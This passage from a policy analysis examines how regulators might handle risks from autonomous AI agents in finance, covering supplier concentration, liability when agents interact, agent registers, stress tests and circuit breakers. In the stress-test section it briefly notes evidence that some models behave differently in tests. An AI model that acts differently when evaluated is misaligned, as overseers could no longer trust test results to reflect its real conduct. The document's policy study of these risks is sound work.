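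Some authorities also look beyond single firms. The Financial Policy Committee's task is to find and reduce risks to the whole financial system, and the FCA has powers over whole markets. Market-wide powers could help with pricing agents. Competition law mainly prohibits agreements between firms, and if two shops' agents both settle on £35 for a kettle, the shops may not have made an agreement. But UK authorities can investigate a market and change how it works even if no firm has broken the law. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), expects to use system-wide powers more often. A full market investigation usually takes more than a year, so it is better suited to dealing with high prices than to responding to a crash.

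Power grids have operators that balance supply and demand across the whole network. In medicine, regulators approve each device separately, and there is no obvious equivalent of a grid operator to monitor how different hospitals' agents affect one another.

### Human decisions and autonomy thresholds

Most of the rules presuppose an accountable firm, which answers for an agent's decision as it would for a clerk's. This counters another criticism, that the rules presuppose a human decision.

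The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, argues in its July reply to the FSB's draft guidance that regulators should judge oversight by whether it works, not by whether a human review step exists (GFMA, 2026). The experiments in which people approved most of the dangerous commands support this view.

The criticism is stronger for payments, because it is unclear whether a customer who gives an agent permission once has authorised all 200 purchases it then makes. By June, the Treasury was planning to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

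Critics also object that general AI frameworks set no threshold for acceptable autonomy. In *Are Today's Governance Frameworks Ready for Agentic AI?*, the RAI Institute finds none in the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework or the AI Act. It also finds no clear rule on who is responsible when one agent delegates a task to another. The institute sells help with these problems, so it has an interest in finding them, but none of the three documents contains a numerical threshold.

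A single limit would make little sense, though, because a mistaken £5,000 payment is minor for a bank but could ruin a café, and a wrong prescription has no obvious price. A more serious omission is that nobody considers the combined total across firms. A bank that sets a sensible ceiling for its own agents has no reason to ask what nineteen other banks allow. Even so, a regulator could hardly cap the total that savings agents may withdraw in an afternoon, because the money belongs to the customers.

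### Suppliers beyond the supervisor's reach

UK financial firms depend heavily on AI from other companies. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53 per cent of firms' most important ("high-materiality") systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns of heavy reliance on a few providers.

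GFMA concedes much of the critics' case here. Banks often cannot see a model's training data or test results, may lack the bargaining power to demand them, and cannot easily switch suppliers. In many countries, financial supervisors have no direct authority over those suppliers. GFMA therefore wants authorities to treat concentration as a systemic risk instead of leaving it to individual firms. Its members have an interest in this because it would reduce their work, but the argument is sound, since a bank cannot reduce other banks' dependence on a supplier they share.

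The UK has begun to use its powers to designate critical third parties. In July, the Treasury designated the cloud providers Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* traces the background to an October 2025 outage that affected numerous financial firms, and to the Treasury Committee's report. In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

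The committee has thus got much of what it wanted on cloud providers. Google and Microsoft also supply AI models, but none of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Adding one would take about six months, with three months for the supplier to respond and up to three more for a decision, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

Designation also covers only part of the problem. Regulators oversee the resilience of a supplier's services to UK financial firms but do not authorise the supplier itself, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. An outage of a shared model is clearly a matter of resilience, but a test for outages would not reveal the fault if the model kept running and led every bank's agent to misread the same news report.

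The EU may reach AI developers sooner. *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). This law also concentrates on resilience, and its reach over foreign companies is uncertain. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that EU regulators could have limited control over cloud providers even where the list includes their EU subsidiaries.

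US federal bank regulators have left agents out of their model risk guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the federal government was also considering an independent body to vet AI models, similar to the one that oversees US brokers. Such a body could examine developers directly, but vetting models one at a time would not show how thousands of agents interact.

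### Who pays when several agents interact?

Suppose a café's purchasing agent needs 100 cartons of milk at £1.50 each. A wholesaler's sales agent offers milk by the case, with 12 cartons in each. The purchasing agent misreads the offer and orders 100 cases, so the café pays £1,800 instead of £150, and most of the milk goes sour. Five parties could bear some of the loss:

| Party | Why it might pay | What it might reply |
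|---|---|---|
| Café owner | Chose the agent and gave it access to money | "I asked for 100 cartons" |
| Wholesaler | Its agent accepted an order 12 times the usual size | The offer was accurate |
| Company that built the purchasing agent | Included no check on quantities | The model misread the offer |
| Model developer | Its model made the mistake | The builder should have tested the agent |
| Bank | Made the payment | The café had authorised the agent |

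Under English contract law, the order would probably bind the café unless the wholesaler knew of the mistake, but no person at the wholesaler saw it. Singapore's highest court faced a similar difficulty in a 2020 case about cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer had known, because the software followed fixed rules the programmer had written. That approach is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote its response to a particular order in advance.

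PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls liability to consumers "wide open", and Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds gaps, especially for model developers. The Financial Policy Committee also regards liability and compensation as unresolved. Courts can still apply contract law and negligence, but few café owners would sue over £1,650, and until someone does, nobody will know how the courts would divide the loss.

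Liability is harder still to establish after a market crash. A court normally asks whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's action. If 400 agents sell the same share, each agent's owner can truthfully say that the price would have fallen anyway.

### Who can see all the agents?

No authority has a complete view of the agents in use. Rathi acknowledged in June that there will be risks "no one firm, regulator or sector can fully see".

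The best UK evidence comes from a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46 per cent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

These percentages count firms and do not measure how much money their agents can move. Two banks in the 46 per cent could affect the system very differently if one bank's agent paid for stationery and the other's managed £10 billion. The survey also runs only once every two years.

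Regulators see trading more clearly. The FCA's data sets grow by a billion rows a day, and it is exploring the use of its own agents to monitor wholesale markets. Such data could show that 30 firms sold the same share within a minute, but the FCA would probably have to ask the firms whether their agents used the same model.

### The case against new rules now

GFMA argues that rigid rules for particular technologies would quickly become obsolete. The FSB's suggestion about "synthetic employees" illustrates the danger. GFMA objected to it in July and the FSB had dropped it by October, but a legislature would have needed much longer to remove it from a law.

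GFMA also warns that countries may adopt conflicting requirements. Its members would bear much of the cost of new rules, so its opposition is unsurprising. But an international bank that had to classify the same agent in five ways would gain little safety from the extra work.

Rathi makes a similar argument from the regulator's side, saying that "Legislation will never keep up". Rathi's example is "buy now, pay later" credit, which took about six years to come under the FCA's regulation. The FCA acted in the meantime, for instance by using existing consumer law in 2022 to get four lenders to change their contract terms.

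News reports can make the FCA sound keener on new rules than it is. *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) described the FCA as calling for tougher AI rules in July, the same month its Mills Review favoured keeping the existing framework.

There is also some time to get the design right, because the Financial Policy Committee thinks the use of agents in systemically important functions is still limited. It wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority.

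The credit example supports relying on general duties where harm builds up over months and the regulator can see it, but it is much less relevant to a crash that is over within an hour. A duty to have "adequate controls" does not determine when an exchange should stop trading, and exchanges cannot negotiate that while prices are falling. General duties therefore suit the conduct of one firm, but measures that require many firms to act at once need precise rules agreed beforehand.

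### What the main proposals would add

**Market-wide circuit breakers** can respond to a fast fall because they work before anyone knows its cause. US exchanges already halt share trading for 15 minutes if a leading index falls by 7 per cent. But a halt also stops people who urgently need to sell, and traders may rush to sell before it begins. China introduced a market-wide breaker on 4 January 2016. It stopped trading that day and again on 7 January, and the authorities then suspended it. A breaker for AI agents alone would let everyone else keep trading, but exchanges would first have to identify the agents' orders. The breaker would also stop any agents that were buying.

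**A register of agents** would help regulators see where firms depend on the same model. Suppose seven of twenty banks (35 per cent) use the same model but handle 60 per cent of all payments. A fault in that model could stop most payments. A list of every agent would soon be out of date, because a firm can start thousands in a day. GFMA wants firms to decide how detailed their inventories should be. A quarterly return listing the model, its task and the largest sum it can move would cost less than a full register and still reveal this concentration.

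**Incident reporting** could reveal that several firms have the same fault. Firms already report operational incidents to the FCA, and 98 per cent of last year's reports concerned technology and cyber issues. But if one bank calls the fault a "payment error" and another calls it "model drift", the regulator may not connect the reports. GFMA supports clearer common terms and suggests the FSB's existing reporting format as a possible model. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) similarly proposes that US states share AI safety reports through an existing financial platform. Using existing channels keeps costs down, although a report written after a crash comes too late to prevent it.

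**Joint stress tests** can show how firms' reactions add up. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell £200 million of bonds if prices fall by 5 per cent, and each expects to find buyers easily. The Bank adds up the planned sales, which total £2 billion, works out how much further prices would fall, and asks the funds what they would do next. The Bank has already run such tests with several rounds. To test AI agents, it could run the agents themselves instead of asking their owners. The results might not hold after the next model update, and Breeden notes evidence that some models behave differently in tests. GFMA is concerned that preparing for extreme scenarios could take money from basic security, where firms can still make improvements.

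**Wider supplier oversight** could require AI developers to release updates in stages. If an update reached two of twenty banks on the first day, a fault would stop two banks instead of twenty. But an update that repairs a security flaw needs to reach everyone quickly, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. Oversight could also make banks complacent. In a letter to the Treasury Committee, the minister Rachel Blake stressed that designating a supplier as a critical third party is not a judgement on its quality and does not reduce firms' own responsibilities (Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026)).

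Breeden's idea of one bank taking over another's basic functions would help after an outage, whatever its cause. But banks would have to pay for capacity they rarely used, and the arrangement would fail if both banks depended on the same model.

**Developer liability** would give AI companies a financial reason to prevent harm that regulators have not foreseen. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for legal changes that would make developers answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Developers would probably raise prices or refuse to supply some uses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as those from a market crash. Even a broader law would not solve the problem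 of the 400 sellers, so liability is better suited to cases like the café's milk than to a crash.

### Risks, rules and remaining gaps

The table applies mainly to the UK:

| Risk | Existing rule | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A shared supplier stops working | Firms' resilience duties and direct oversight of nine suppliers | None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, and firms may have no substitute |
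| Agents with similar models all sell at once | Trading limits, kill functions and exchange halts | Nobody knows how many agents share a model, and no halt is designed for faulty AI |
| Customers' agents withdraw deposits together | Banks must hold liquid assets | The assumed withdrawals reflect the behaviour of human savers |
| Pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement | Authorities can investigate and change a market | Investigations are slow, and the ban on agreements may not apply |
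| An error passes between firms' agents | Each firm must control its own systems | Nobody routinely traces an error from one firm to the next |
| Several parties' agents cause a loss | Contract, negligence and payment law | Courts have not settled how to divide the loss |
| Hospitals' agents all order the same drug | Manufacturers must warn the government of likely shortages | The warning may come after the agents have placed their orders |
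| Agents switch on many car chargers at once | New home chargers must include a random delay | Other devices that agents control may have no delay |
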